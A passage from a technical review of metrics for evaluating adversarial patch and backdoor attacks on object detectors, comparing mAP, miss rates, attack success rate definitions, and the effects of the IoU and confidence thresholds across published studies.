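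The table gives results for two of the detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DINO. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, the medium patch measures 10 by 20, and the large patch consists of two medium patches.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Faster R-CNN: miss rate | DINO: mAP | DINO: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.9 | 4.3% | 68.2 | 14.1% |
| small | 59.4 | 15.4% | 60.4 | 32.0% |
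| medium | 46.5 | 22.4% | 52.6 | 35.4% |
| large | 18.2 | 50.0% | 39.5 | 62.8% |

Under the small patch, DINO's mAP is one point higher than Faster R-CNN's. At their operating points, however, DINO misses 32.0% of signs and Faster R-CNN misses 15.4%. Choosing the detector with the higher mAP under attack would therefore mean choosing the one that misses about twice as many signs.

Much of this gap existed before the attack, since DINO already missed 14.1% of unpatched signs and Faster R-CNN missed 4.3%. But the small patch also lowered mAP more for Faster R-CNN (13.5 points, compared with 7.8 for DINO) and raised the miss rate more for DINO (17.9 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for Faster R-CNN). The same was true of the medium and large patches.

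Low-confidence boxes are a better explanation than dilution, which is unlikely because the patches went on the signs being scored. With the large patch, DINO found 37.2% of signs at its operating point, yet its mAP was 39.5. AP cannot exceed the highest recall in the ranking, because precision is never above 1. If both figures average over the same classes, and a sign counted as found at an IoU of 0.5, part of that mAP must have come from boxes below the operating point. In that case, DINO had still located and correctly labelled some signs, but with too little confidence for a deployed system to report them.

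REAP-S has a more extreme case. The small patch made Faster R-CNN miss 89.1% of the small diamond-shaped signs it had previously found, but only 6.1% of the large ones. In a separate table, its AP under attack was 53.3 for small diamonds and 61.0 for large ones, a difference of only 7.7 points. That table does not state the patch size, so the two sets of results are comparable only if it was the same.

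These results show that mAP does not determine the miss rate, even when both are measured on the same images, but they do not show that DINO is the less safe detector. The miss rate depends on the chosen threshold, and with a lower one DINO would have found more signs but raised more false alarms. Hingun and colleagues do not report how many false alarms each detector raised at its threshold, so DINO may have missed more signs but raised fewer false alarms. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score is also only one way to balance missed signs against false alarms, and a carmaker might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one stop sign.

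Hingun and colleagues also made a separate set of patches for each detector, and one set may have been better. Comparing several attacks on one detector at a fixed threshold avoids most of these problems.

### Recent studies that report both measures

The 2026 study of radar images, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, makes such a comparison. It tested four attacks on one ship detector, YOLOv5-M. Ships are the only class, so no other classes dilute the score.

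| Attack | mAP | Miss rate | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.1 | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 65.8 | 6.5% | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | 67.5 | 8.7% | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 48.8 | 30.4% | 0.668 |
| Adversarial Attenuation Patch | 16.2 | 41.3% | 1.021 |

All three measures agree on the two strongest attacks but not on the two weakest. DPatch looks stronger by mAP, but RobustDPatch caused more misses and almost three times as many false boxes. RobustDPatch may have moved boxes across the operating point without changing the ranking much, but the study does not report the confidences needed to confirm this. The reversal is weak evidence about these two attacks because the test set had only 100 images, so a difference of 2.2 percentage points in the miss rate may reflect only a handful of ships.

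Work on backdoors shows a larger discrepancy. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a small mark, the trigger, later makes objects disappear from its detections. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier backdoor called UBA, whose inventors had judged it by mAP on images where every object carried the trigger. The paper compared that score with the share of objects that the detector no longer found under the correct class.

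| Detector with the UBA backdoor | mAP with triggers | Objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65% |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88% |

Faster R-CNN still found more than half of the marked objects and FCOS more than two thirds, even though UBA had nearly destroyed all three detectors as measured by mAP. Dunnett and colleagues noticed that UBA often produced duplicate boxes and stray boxes near the target, which lower precision without hiding anything. They call mAP a poor proxy for disappearance. Their two measures come from somewhat different tests, because they placed the trigger on one object at a time when counting losses. That could explain some of the gap, but with their own backdoor, all three detectors had an mAP below 1 and lost at least 96.9% of the marked objects.

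Here mAP makes an attack look more successful at hiding objects than it was, which is the opposite of the error caused by dilution. The extra boxes are real errors that a count of lost objects would leave out, but they are not disappearances. A detector with an mAP of 4 under attack could therefore have lost nearly all its targets or still be finding most of them.

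## Defining a successful attack on one object

Most studies report the outcome of an attack on single objects as an attack success rate (ASR), but not all calculate it the same way. An evaluator has to decide what counts as a success, which objects to include, what to compare the attacked output with, and whether to count objects, images or video frames. Each decision can change the result by tens of percentage points for the same detector output.

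### Vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication

Chow and colleagues define success separately for the three targeted effects in their TOG family of attacks: vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication. A fall in mAP would hardly distinguish these effects. On one YOLOv3 detector, mAP fell from 83.43% to 0.32% under the vanishing attack, 0.25% under fabrication and about 3% under mislabelling.

Their success rates compare the boxes that the detector reports on the clean image ("clean boxes") with those it reports on the attacked image ("attacked boxes"). For a chosen IoU threshold t:

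vanishing rate = clean boxes that no attacked box overlaps with IoU ≥ t / all clean boxes

mislabelling rate = clean boxes that an attacked box with the chosen wrong label overlaps with IoU ≥ t / all clean boxes

fabrication rate = images with more attacked boxes than clean boxes / all images

The vanishing rate ignores class, so a vanishing attack fails if a car's box stays in place but its label changes to "boat". Hingun and colleagues would count this as a success, because they include any traffic sign that the detector misses or misclassifies. Dunnett and colleagues also count an object as gone once the detector stops reporting its original class. Which rule is better depends on the detector's use. A vehicle that brakes for any obstacle may still brake for the "boat", but a driver-assistance system that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign misses the instruction to stop, just as it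 would if the sign went undetected.

Ignoring class can also hide a lost detection. If a cyclist's "person" box disappears but the "bicycle" box overlaps the same area closely enough, the person still counts as detected in the vanishing rate.

A different weakness of the fabrication rate is that it compares only the number of boxes. An attack that hides three real objects and adds three false ones scores nothing, and adding one box counts as much as adding fifty. The number of false boxes per image is a better measure of the attack's scale.

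Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, study mislabelling attacks on one "victim" object at a time. An attack succeeds if the detector reports the chosen wrong label on the victim with an IoU above 0.3. They choose a label that is absent from the original image, so that a correct detection of a real object of that class cannot be counted as a success.

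Cai and colleagues' attack also relabels other objects or adds false ones to make the wrong label more plausible. To relabel a bird as a table, for example, it may relabel a second bird as a chair. These "helper" objects would lower mAP whether or not the detector labeled the first bird a table. They rejected mAP because it takes all objects into account.

An attack can fail by this rule and still disrupt detection. In one example, a version of the attack without helpers was meant to make the detector label a cow as a sofa, but the detector reported nothing near the cow. The mislabelling attack failed, though the same result would count as a success for a vanishing attack.

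Chow and colleagues partly address this problem with a second score, the misdetection rate, which counts any wrong label on a correctly placed box. When they tried to give objects the label that the detector considered least likely, they succeeded on fewer than 80%, but nearly all the objects received some wrong label. The success rate for the chosen label supports a claim that the attacker controls the label, while the misdetection rate supports a claim that the detector no longer recognises the object.

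### When the correct label survives

The mislabelling rules of Chow et al. and Cai et al. check whether the wrong label appears, but not whether the correct one has disappeared. Both labels can survive non-maximum suppression and end up on the same object.

Dunnett and colleagues found that this happens often with BadDet, an earlier backdoor attack that trains a detector to give marked objects a wrong label. They added a second measure, the True Detection Rate (TDR), the share of marked objects that the detector still reports under their original class. The table compares BadDet with their own backdoor, BadDet+, on COCO.

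| Backdoor | Detector | Wrong label reported (ASR) | Correct label still reported (TDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet | FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% |
| BadDet | Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% |
| BadDet | DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% |
| BadDet+ | FCOS | 99.28% | 2.78% |
| BadDet+ | Faster R-CNN | 99.45% | 3.18% |
| BadDet+ | DINO | 97.27% | 1.54% |

The two backdoors have similar ASRs, but BadDet usually added the wrong label without removing the correct one. With FCOS as the detector, the wrong label appeared on 99.45% of objects and the correct label remained on 75.94%. BadDet therefore replaced the correct label on at least 23.5% of objects (99.45 − 75.94) and at most 24.1% (100 − 75.94).

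The gap was even wider on photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger. Under the BadDet attack, Faster R-CNN output the wrong label on 94.06% of the signs (the ASR), but it also output the correct label on 99.01%. The attack therefore replaced the correct label on fewer than 1% of the signs.

An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by recording two yes-or-no answers for every object.

| | Correct label gone | Correct label still reported |
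|---|---|---|
| Wrong label reported | label replaced | both labels on one object |
| Wrong label not reported | object missed, or given some other label | attack failed |

If an object gets both the correct and the wrong label, later software that acts only on the most confident box may still use the wrong label. ASR and TDR do not show which of the two boxes has the higher confidence, so a study of such a system should report that too.

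### Objects found before the attack

An attack cannot make a detector lose an object that it had already missed. Hingun and colleagues therefore divide by the signs that the detector found without a patch:

success rate = objects found before the attack and not found after it / objects found before the attack

The miss rate instead divides by all annotated objects, and it can differ greatly from the attack success rate. Hingun and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN on images containing patches, a defence called adversarial training. On REAP-S, the simpler version of their benchmark, this detector missed 17.4% of signs without a patch and 18.7% with a small one, while the attack's success rate was 5.1%.

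The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 signs. Without the patch, the detector misses 174 and finds 826. The patch then makes it lose 5.1% of the 826, or about 42. That would bring the total to 216 missed signs, but the miss rate of 18.7% means there were only 187. The detector must have found about 29 signs with the patch that it had missed without it. (These numbers are approximate, because the published rates appear to be averages over sign classes.)

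About 145 of the 187 misses therefore had nothing to do with the patch, so quoting 18.7% as the effect of the attack would overstate it several times over. The rise in the miss rate, 1.3 percentage points, understates the effect because the 29 newly found signs cancel out most of the 42 lost ones.

The adversarially trained DINO is a more extreme case. Its miss rate fell from 6.1% to 1.1% when the small patch was present, possibly because the model had overfitted to patches during training. The attack's success rate was 0.1%. A success rate cannot go below zero, so it cannot show that an attack improved detection.

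The miss rate suits questions about the whole system, such as how many stop signs a car will overlook on a road where someone has put up patches, while the success rate isolates the patch's effect. But each detector has its own set of eligible objects, so success rates are harder to compare between detectors. A weak detector may find only the large, clear signs, which are often harder to hide, so the attack may have a lower success rate against it than against a better detector that also finds small signs. Comparing the detectors only on signs that both found removes this difference.

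Dunnett and colleagues use a broader denominator. They count every object whose shorter side is at least 40 pixels, because they scale the trigger to a tenth of that side and leave it out if it would be under 4 pixels. The detector need not have found the object beforehand, so some of the 28.65% of objects that FCOS lost under the UBA backdoor may be ordinary misses. In one of their traffic-sign tests, UBA's success rate against Faster R-CNN was 0.00%. With this denominator, that is possible only if the detector found every sign, so ordinary misses were evidently rare in that test.

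### Human annotation or the detector's clean output

Chow and colleagues use the detector's own output on the clean image as the reference. This needs no annotation, so it works on any new photograph or video, and it counts only objects that the detector reported before the attack. However, it also treats the detector's mistakes as objects.

In the street photograph from the first section, the detector reported five boxes, one of which mislabeled a postbox as a "person". If an attack removes only that box, the vanishing rate is 20%, even though the output has improved. According to the human annotations, the attack hid none of the three objects that the detector had found.

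In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a car detector on clean overhead images and removed its false positives by hand. This gave them a checked list of eligible cars with much less work than drawing a box around every car.

The choice of reference can also decide whether a small shift of a box counts as a successful attack. Suppose an annotated box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's clean box is the same size but 33 pixels too far right. Their IoU is 67/133, or 0.504, just enough for a match at a threshold of 0.5. If the attack shifts the detector's box one more pixel to the right, the IoU falls to 66/134, or 0.493, and the object counts as lost. But the clean and attacked boxes have an IoU of 0.98 with each other, so the same attack fails if the clean output is the reference.

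Conversely, the clean-output rule can count an object as lost even though the detector found it both before and after the attack. If the clean box is 20 pixels too far left and the attacked box 20 pixels too far right, each has an IoU of 0.67 with the annotation, but their IoU with each other is only 60/140, or 0.43.

Human annotation is the better reference for claims about real objects, provided that the evaluator counts only objects the detector found before the attack. Otherwise, the evaluator needs another way to separate the attack's errors from ordinary ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this by hand in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*. Their attack puts coloured strips across the picture by beaming electromagnetic waves at the camera's cable. They took 94 pairs of street photographs, with one of each pair under attack,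 and had at least three people annotate them, settling the labels by majority vote. They then removed the errors that they did not attribute to the attack.

Another team might make those judgements differently. Zhang and colleagues had paired photographs, so they could also have used a fixed rule that counted an object as hidden only if the detector found it in the normal photograph and missed it in the attacked one.

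### Objects, images and video frames

Zhang and colleagues count an image as a success if the attack hides or fabricates at least one object in it, so the success rate tends to rise with the number of objects in the image.

Suppose an attack hides each person with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. In an image of five people, the probability that the detector misses at least one of them because of the attack is:

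1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If an attack has a 20% chance of hiding each person, independently of the others, it hides at least one person in 67% of images with five people and 89% of images with ten. The success rate on five-person images would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, if success meant hiding all five people.

Detections lost in the same image are rarely independent, since a coloured strip can cover several people at once. Suppose each image contains five people, an attack hides 20% of all people, and an image counts as a success if at least one person is hidden. If the attack always hides either all five people or none, it succeeds on 20% of images. If it always hides exactly one, it succeeds on 100%. Converting a per-image rate into a per-object rate therefore requires more information.

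The per-image rate is useful when a single miss is enough to cause an accident. But researchers cannot use it to compare attacks between studies with different numbers of people per image.

The success rate also depends on how results are combined across images. Suppose an attack hides the only person in one image but none of the nine people in another. Pooling the people gives a success rate of 10%, while averaging the two images' rates gives 50%. Pooling gives crowded images more weight, whereas averaging by image makes a person who appears alone count for more than one in a crowd.

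Dunnett and colleagues count objects and attack them one at a time. A photograph with seven suitable objects becomes seven test images, each with a trigger on a different object. Any change in the attacked object's detection then comes from its own trigger, not a neighbour's. The method needs more runs of the detector and does not show what happens when several objects with triggers appear together.

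The definition of success also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Cai and colleagues start without helper objects, test the altered image on the target detector, and add helpers one at a time until the attack succeeds or no helpers remain. Each target gets up to six attempts and counts as a success if any of them works.

This attack succeeded against 29.2% of targets on PASCAL VOC images with the smallest pixel changes, averaged over six detectors that it had not used to compute the changes. The version without helpers, which had only one attempt, succeeded against 17.6%, and a version that added randomly chosen helpers step by step succeeded against 26.7%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on choosing helpers that fit the scene, and some of it may have come from having more attempts.

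Video adds another possible unit, the frame. Du and colleagues filmed three cars from a tall building and a drone, with and without printed patches. For each car, they calculated a normalised detection rate:

normalised detection rate = share of frames in which the detector finds the car with the patch / share of frames in which it finds the car without the patch

If the detector finds a car in 90% of normal frames and 36% of frames with the patch, the rate is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. Lower values mean a stronger attack. Dividing by the detection rate in normal frames corrects for frames in which the detector would probably have missed the car even without the patch, much as the eligibility rule does for photographs.

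Their 1,084 frames of car-park footage with patches are not independent tests, because they show the same three cars at 25 frames per second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The share of frames in which a detector misses a car also doesn't show how the misses are spread over time. A detector that misses a car in 50 of 100 frames may miss it in every other frame, and tracking software can often fill those gaps. It may instead miss the car for two seconds in a row, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres. The longest run of missed frames would distinguish the two cases.

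### Falls in mAP called "attack success rate"

Some papers use the name ASR for a quantity that does not count objects at all. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Local Attack*, define it as the relative fall in mAP:

ASR = 1 − mAP(attacked) / mAP(clean)

One paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.90 for a detector on PASCAL VOC, meaning that the detector lost 90% of its mAP. But the attack may have hidden more or less than 90% of the objects.

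The three images from the section on COCO mAP, which contain four cars in total, show how different the two quantities can be. The correct boxes have confidences of 0.92, 0.64 and 0.30, and the false box has a confidence of 0.81. At an operating point of 0.25, the detector finds three of the four cars. Because there is only one class, AP50 can be used in place of mAP, and it starts at 0.625.

| Attack | AP50 after | Relative fall in AP50 | Share of found cars lost |
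|---|---|---|---|
| the boxes at 0.64 and 0.30 disappear | 0.25 | 60% | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| five false "car" boxes appear, all above 0.92 | 0.25 | 60% | 0 of 3, or 0% |
| every confidence falls to a fifth of its value | 0.625 | 0% | 3 of 3, or 100% |

The first two attacks are equally successful by the mAP-based definition, although the second hides no cars. The third has an ASR of zero even though it hides every car the detector previously detected.

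The same paper can use both meanings of attack success rate (ASR). *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that hides objects by changing only the background. In a digital test on COCO, the attack reduced the mAP of YOLOv5x at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.689 to 0.261, a relative fall of 62.1%. In a physical test, a bottle was filmed in front of a screen showing the attack pattern, and YOLOv5x's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The paper plots both sets of results as ASR. The physical attack was not necessarily stronger, because the digital test used a different measure and had many objects per scene.

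Zhang and colleagues' results show that the choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. They tested YOLOv8 as trained on COCO, and again after further training on their own attack-free photographs. On the street photographs, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of images before the extra training and 59.57% after. They conclude that the training made the detector more robust.

The relative fall in mAP suggests the opposite. Before the extra training, the attack reduced mAP from 26.9% to 21.0%, a relative fall of 22%. Afterwards, the relative fall was 54%, even though mAP under attack had risen to over 30%, because the training had raised clean mAP by a larger proportion. A paper that reported only "ASR" could therefore present the training as a defence or as a weakness, depending on how it defined the term.

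The relative fall in mAP is a reasonable summary of overall damage, but calling it that, rather than an attack success rate (ASR), would avoid confusion. If a paper reports an ASR without defining it, the figure cannot be used in a comparison.

### Average fall in confidence

A success rate records only whether the attack made the detector miss an object it had found. If an attack lowers the detector's confidence in a car from 0.95 to 0.55 and the operating point is 0.50, it counts as a failure, the same as an attack with no effect, whereas graded measures capture the partial effect.

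Du and colleagues use the average objectness reduction rate, where objectness is the score for the presence of any object. For each car, they take the clean score s and the attacked score s′, and then average this quantity over all cars:

(s − s′) / s

They lower the threshold almost to zero and take the highest-scoring box that overlaps the original one enough, so that even cars the detector would no longer report have an attacked score. In the digital tests without simulated weather, their best patches lowered objectness by 71% to 88% on average. Patches of random noise lowered it by 22% to 51%, so the optimised pattern does not account for the whole effect.

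For the filmed cars, Du and colleagues divided the average score with the patch by the average score without it. This ratio ranged from about 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the car, the lighting and the type of patch. With only three cars, a count of successes would have shown little of this variation.

Researchers developing an attack can also use graded scores to tell whether a change brings it closer to success, even before the attack hides any object. These scores do not require an operating point, which helps when the attacker does not know the one in use.

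An average fall in confidence can rank attacks in the wrong order for a deployed system. Suppose two cars have scores of 0.95 and 0.55, and the detector reports anything at or above 0.50. One attack lowers the first score to 0.57 and leaves the second alone, so the average reduction is 20% and the detector still reports both cars. Another lowers only the second score, to 0.44, so the average reduction is 10% but the detector no longer reports the second car.

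Even a large fall in an object's score may not hide it from the detector. In Du and colleagues' photographs of physical patches, the scores of three cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.288, 0.315 and 0.396. These scores are below the threshold of 0.5 that they used to mark detections, but with a threshold of 0.25 the detector would still have reported all three cars.

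## Setting the overlap and confidence thresholds

Du and colleagues' three cars count as hidden at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and as found at 0.25. The overlap threshold can also change a result. Suppose an annotated box is 100 by 100 pixels and, under attack, the detector reports a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. The attack has hidden the object if the matching rule requires an IoU of 0.5, but not if it requires 0.3.

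### How much overlap to require

If a predicted box has the same dimensions as the annotated box but is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU is (1 − s) / (1 + s). If it lies entirely inside the annotated box, its IoU is the share of the annotated area that it covers. The table shows how much error of each kind a threshold allows.

| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift | Smallest box inside the object |
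|---|---|---|
| any overlap | just under the full width | any size |
| 0.3 | 54% of the width | 30% of the area |
| 0.5 | 33% of the width | 50% of the area |
| 0.75 | 14% of the width | 75% of the area |
| 0.9 | 5% of the width | 90% of the area |

The main argument for 0.5 is that most detection studies use it, which makes results easier to compare. Some evidence also suggests that human annotations are reliable at this level but not far above it. In *RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026), two experts outlined rip currents, and each re-annotated 200 of the other's frames without seeing the original labels. Between 95% and 98% of the matched pairs had an IoU above 0.5, depending on the type of outline, but only 52% to 68% exceeded 0.75. Rip currents have blurred edges, and experts would presumably agree more closely on cars. Even so, a success rate at 0.75 or 0.9 partly depends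 on where the annotator happened to draw the outline.

With a strict IoU threshold, an object can also count as lost when its box has only shifted slightly. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, by Liang, Luo and Yuan, tests this on images that each show one person wearing a patch. They raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and recalculated the attack success rate for each model. Against the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B, it rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, although the model returned a box every time. Against InternVL3-2B, it rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%. In most successful attacks on that model, there was no box at all, which counts as a miss at any threshold. Qwen3-VL-2B is therefore much more robust than InternVL3-2B at 0.5 but much less robust at 0.9.

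Li and Shafto use an IoU threshold of 0.3, as do Cai and colleagues, but a low threshold has opposite effects in the two studies. Li and Shafto's vanishing attack succeeds when no correct box remains on the target, so lowering the threshold makes success harder. Cai and colleagues' mislabelling attack succeeds when a box with the wrong label appears on the target, so lowering the threshold makes success easier. For example, a "sofa" box the same size as a cow's box but shifted sideways by half its width would count. Using a low threshold for vanishing and a higher one for mislabelling therefore helps avoid overstating an attack's success.

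Lowering the overlap threshold to 0.3 also makes objects eligible for the count if the detector located them poorly before the attack, and some of these may be easy to hide.

Instead of IoU, *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a defence that offers a mathematical guarantee against patches that hide objects, measures overlap as the share of the object's area that a box covers. For the box shifted by half its width, this share is 0.5, whereas the IoU is 0.33. The measure is suitable for testing whether the detector noticed the object, because making a box too large does not lower the score. But a single box around the entire image would cover every object completely, so a study that uses this measure also needs a limit on box size.

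### Small objects and crowds

A fixed IoU threshold is stricter for small objects. Suppose an attack shifts every box sideways by five pixels. For a nearby pedestrian 100 pixels wide, the IoU is still 0.90, but for a distant one 12 pixels wide, it falls to 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, the distant pedestrian would be counted as hidden even though the detector still reports both. Annotation errors of a pixel or two also matter more for small objects. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore easier to justify for drone or long-range images. Reporting results separately by object size would show whether the choice of threshold mattered.

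In a crowd, a low overlap threshold can make a successful attack look like a failure. Suppose two people stand side by side, with annotated boxes 50 pixels wide and equally tall, one 25 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes have an IoU of 25/75, or 0.33. If an attack removes the first person's detected box, the second person's detected box still has an IoU of about 0.33 with the first person's annotated box. A program that only checks whether any detected box overlaps the first person will report a failed attack at a threshold of 0.3 and a successful one at 0.5.

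One-to-one matching removes this problem. If the program assigns each box only to the person it overlaps most, the remaining box belongs to the second person and the first counts as lost at either threshold. A study of crowded scenes can then use 0.3 without counting a neighbour's box as a detection of the missed person.

### The Practical Attack Success Rate

Cao and colleagues argue that even an IoU threshold of 0.3 would be too strict for a self-driving car, which they expect to brake for the loose and fragmented boxes in their photographs. These boxes appear because most patches work by lowering confidence. When the best-placed box on a pedestrian falls below the confidence threshold, a badly placed box with a moderate score may remain. Cao and colleagues conclude that mAP and the ordinary success rate, which requires an IoU of 0.5, both overstate how effective attacks are.

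Their alternative, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), works as follows:

1. Keep the images in which the detector reports at least one person without a patch.
2. Put the patch on every person the detector reported.
3. Count a person as hidden only if no reported box overlaps them at all.
4. Count an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

PASR is the share of the images from step 1 that count as successes.

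Cao and colleagues designed their patch, P3A, with PASR in mind. They train it to lower the product of a box's confidence and its IoU with the largest person in the image, whereas T-SEA, the earlier method they compare it with, lowers only confidence. P3A's PASR, averaged over eight datasets not used for training, was higher than T-SEA's in 61 of the 64 combinations of training and test detector. This is to be expected, since the metric and the attack come from the same paper.

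mAP and PASR ranked the two methods in the same order in 58 combinations. The table shows three of the six exceptions. A lower mAP or a higher PASR means a stronger attack.

| Patch trained on | Tested on | mAP: T-SEA | mAP: P3A | PASR: T-SEA | PASR: P3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3-tiny | 10.83 | 3.21 | 80.09% | 75.34% |
| YOLOv4 | YOLOv3 | 28.32 | 30.56 | 35.97% | 41.29% |
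| YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv3 | 35.14 | 40.64 | 47.89% | 56.73% |

With YOLOv3-tiny as both source and target, P3A is clearly stronger than T-SEA by mAP but weaker by PASR. As with mAP, P3A does better on the ordinary success rate, with 92.09% against 85.28% for T-SEA. P3A left more people without a well-fitting box, but there were fewer images in which at least one person had no overlapping box.

Reversals were more common on two datasets of smaller photographs, INRIA and COCO, occurring in six of 16 comparisons. The largest gap came from patches trained on YOLOv3 and tested on COCO with seven other detectors. P3A reduced mAP to 24.27 and T-SEA only to 47.77, yet T-SEA had the higher PASR, 38.88% against 31.62%. People fill more of these photographs, which may be why stray boxes touched them more often.

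Cao and colleagues take such reversals as evidence that mAP does not reflect an attack's true effect. The reversals do show that the measures differ, but which one better reflects the danger on the road depends on how a car responds to a partial box. They argue that the car would brake, but they do not test this with a braking system.

Its physical test avoids the choice of an overlap threshold by measuring how long a person goes completely undetected. Cao and colleagues filmed from inside a car as they drove at about 7 km/h towards a standing person wearing a patch printed on A4 paper. With P3A, the detector YOLOv4-tiny reported no box on the person for 2.30 seconds in a row, compared with 0.30 seconds for T-SEA and 0.40 for an older patch, AdvPatch. It detected the person reliably when they held a blank sheet. Zero overlap is a sensible criterion here because only one person was in view.

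### Problems with requiring zero overlap

When people stand close together, a neighbour's box can make PASR count a successful attack as a failure. Suppose two pedestrians have annotated boxes 50 pixels wide that overlap by 5 pixels. The patch removes the detector's box for the first pedestrian, but the box for the second still overlaps the first pedestrian's annotated box, with an IoU of 5/95, or about 0.05. PASR therefore counts the first pedestrian as detected. If that pedestrian is stepping into the road and the other is waiting on the pavement, the remaining box is of little use to the car. The formula also has no condition on class, so a box around a parked car behind the pedestrian would have the same effect unless the evaluator first discards all boxes except those labelled "person".

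Counting by image instead raises the result. A person whom no box overlaps also counts as undetected at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, so the zero-overlap rate for individual people cannot exceed the ordinary success rate. PASR often exceeds it because one hidden person makes the whole image a success. Suppose each image contains five people, well apart. For each person independently, the attack has a 10% chance of removing every box and another 10% chance of leaving only one box, with an overlap above zero but below 0.5. The ordinary success rate is 20%, but PASR is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

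Cao and colleagues' results contain many such cases, even for patches of random noise. On Faster R-CNN, random patches had an ordinary success rate of 17.04% and a PASR of 23.07%, and their PASR was higher than their ordinary success rate on seven of the eight detectors. A PASR in the thirties is therefore less impressive than it seems. For example, a P3A patch trained on YOLOv2 reached a PASR of 35.74% on YOLOv5, where random noise reached 22.14%.

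Cao and colleagues justify the measure by citing FMVSS 127, a US regulation on automatic emergency braking that they describe as requiring a 100% pass rate in a mandated test. That requirement supports counting an image as dangerous when one pedestrian disappears, but it doesn't establish how much of a pedestrian a box has to cover.

Liang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They consider badly placed boxes potentially more dangerous than missing ones, because software that uses the detector's output may be unable to tell a confident, well-formed box in the wrong place from a correct detection. Some of the models they tested put the box around the patch instead of the person. If a person 100 pixels wide and 300 tall wears a patch 50 pixels square, a box that fits the patch exactly has an IoU of 0.08 with the person. The attack therefore succeeds at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 but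 fails under the zero-overlap rule. Yet a car that estimates distance from the height of the box would place a person ten metres away at 60 metres, and may brake far too late.

Whether a loose box is harmless depends on the software that receives it. A parking sensor that stops for anything in its path may need only a box that barely overlaps the object, while a system that predicts where a pedestrian will walk needs a fairly accurate one. When nobody has tested that software, the safest course is to report the share of people lost at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and the share with no overlapping box of their own after one-to-one matching. An image-level rate can be reported as well, but the zero-overlap rule should also be applied per person.

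### How the confidence threshold changes the ranking

The confidence threshold can matter even more. Liang and colleagues recalculated their success rates against six detectors at four confidence thresholds each. They used higher thresholds for ordinary detectors than for open-vocabulary ones, which tend to operate at lower confidences. YOLO-World is an open-vocabulary detector, as are GDINO-Tiny and GDINO-Base, two sizes of Grounding DINO. With the IoU threshold fixed at 0.5, the success rates against the ordinary detectors were as follows, in per cent.

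| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 |

Against the open-vocabulary detectors, the rates varied far more.

| Confidence threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
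| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

YOLO11s is vulnerable at every confidence threshold, and the attack's success rate against it rises by only 16.6 percentage points between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7. Against GDINO-Tiny, the rate rises from 4.5% at 0.1 to 63.6% at 0.3. GDINO-Tiny looks more robust than YOLO-World at 0.1, but at 0.3 the attack succeeds against GDINO-Tiny more than three times as often as against YOLO-World. If the same people were eligible at both thresholds, GDINO-Tiny still had a well-placed box with a confidence between 0.1 and 0.3 on about 59% of them.

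The default confidence thresholds in this study are 0.5 for ordinary detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. At those settings, GDINO-Tiny and YOLO26s appear about equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 63.6% and 65.3%. With both thresholds set to 0.1, the rates fall to 4.5% and 40.7%. A confidence of 0.1 may mean different things in each detector, so using the same threshold for both is not necessarily fairer.

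Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.1 as a defence will usually make the detector report more false boxes, which the tables do not count. The extra boxes also make it more likely that one matches the person by chance.

The success rate rises with the confidence threshold for all six detectors, but raising the threshold can also lower the rate, because the threshold also determines which objects are eligible. Suppose an attack lowers one person's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 and another's from 0.40 to 0.10. At a threshold of 0.3, both people are eligible and one is lost, so the success rate is 50%. At 0.5, only the first is eligible and the detector still finds that person, so the rate is zero.

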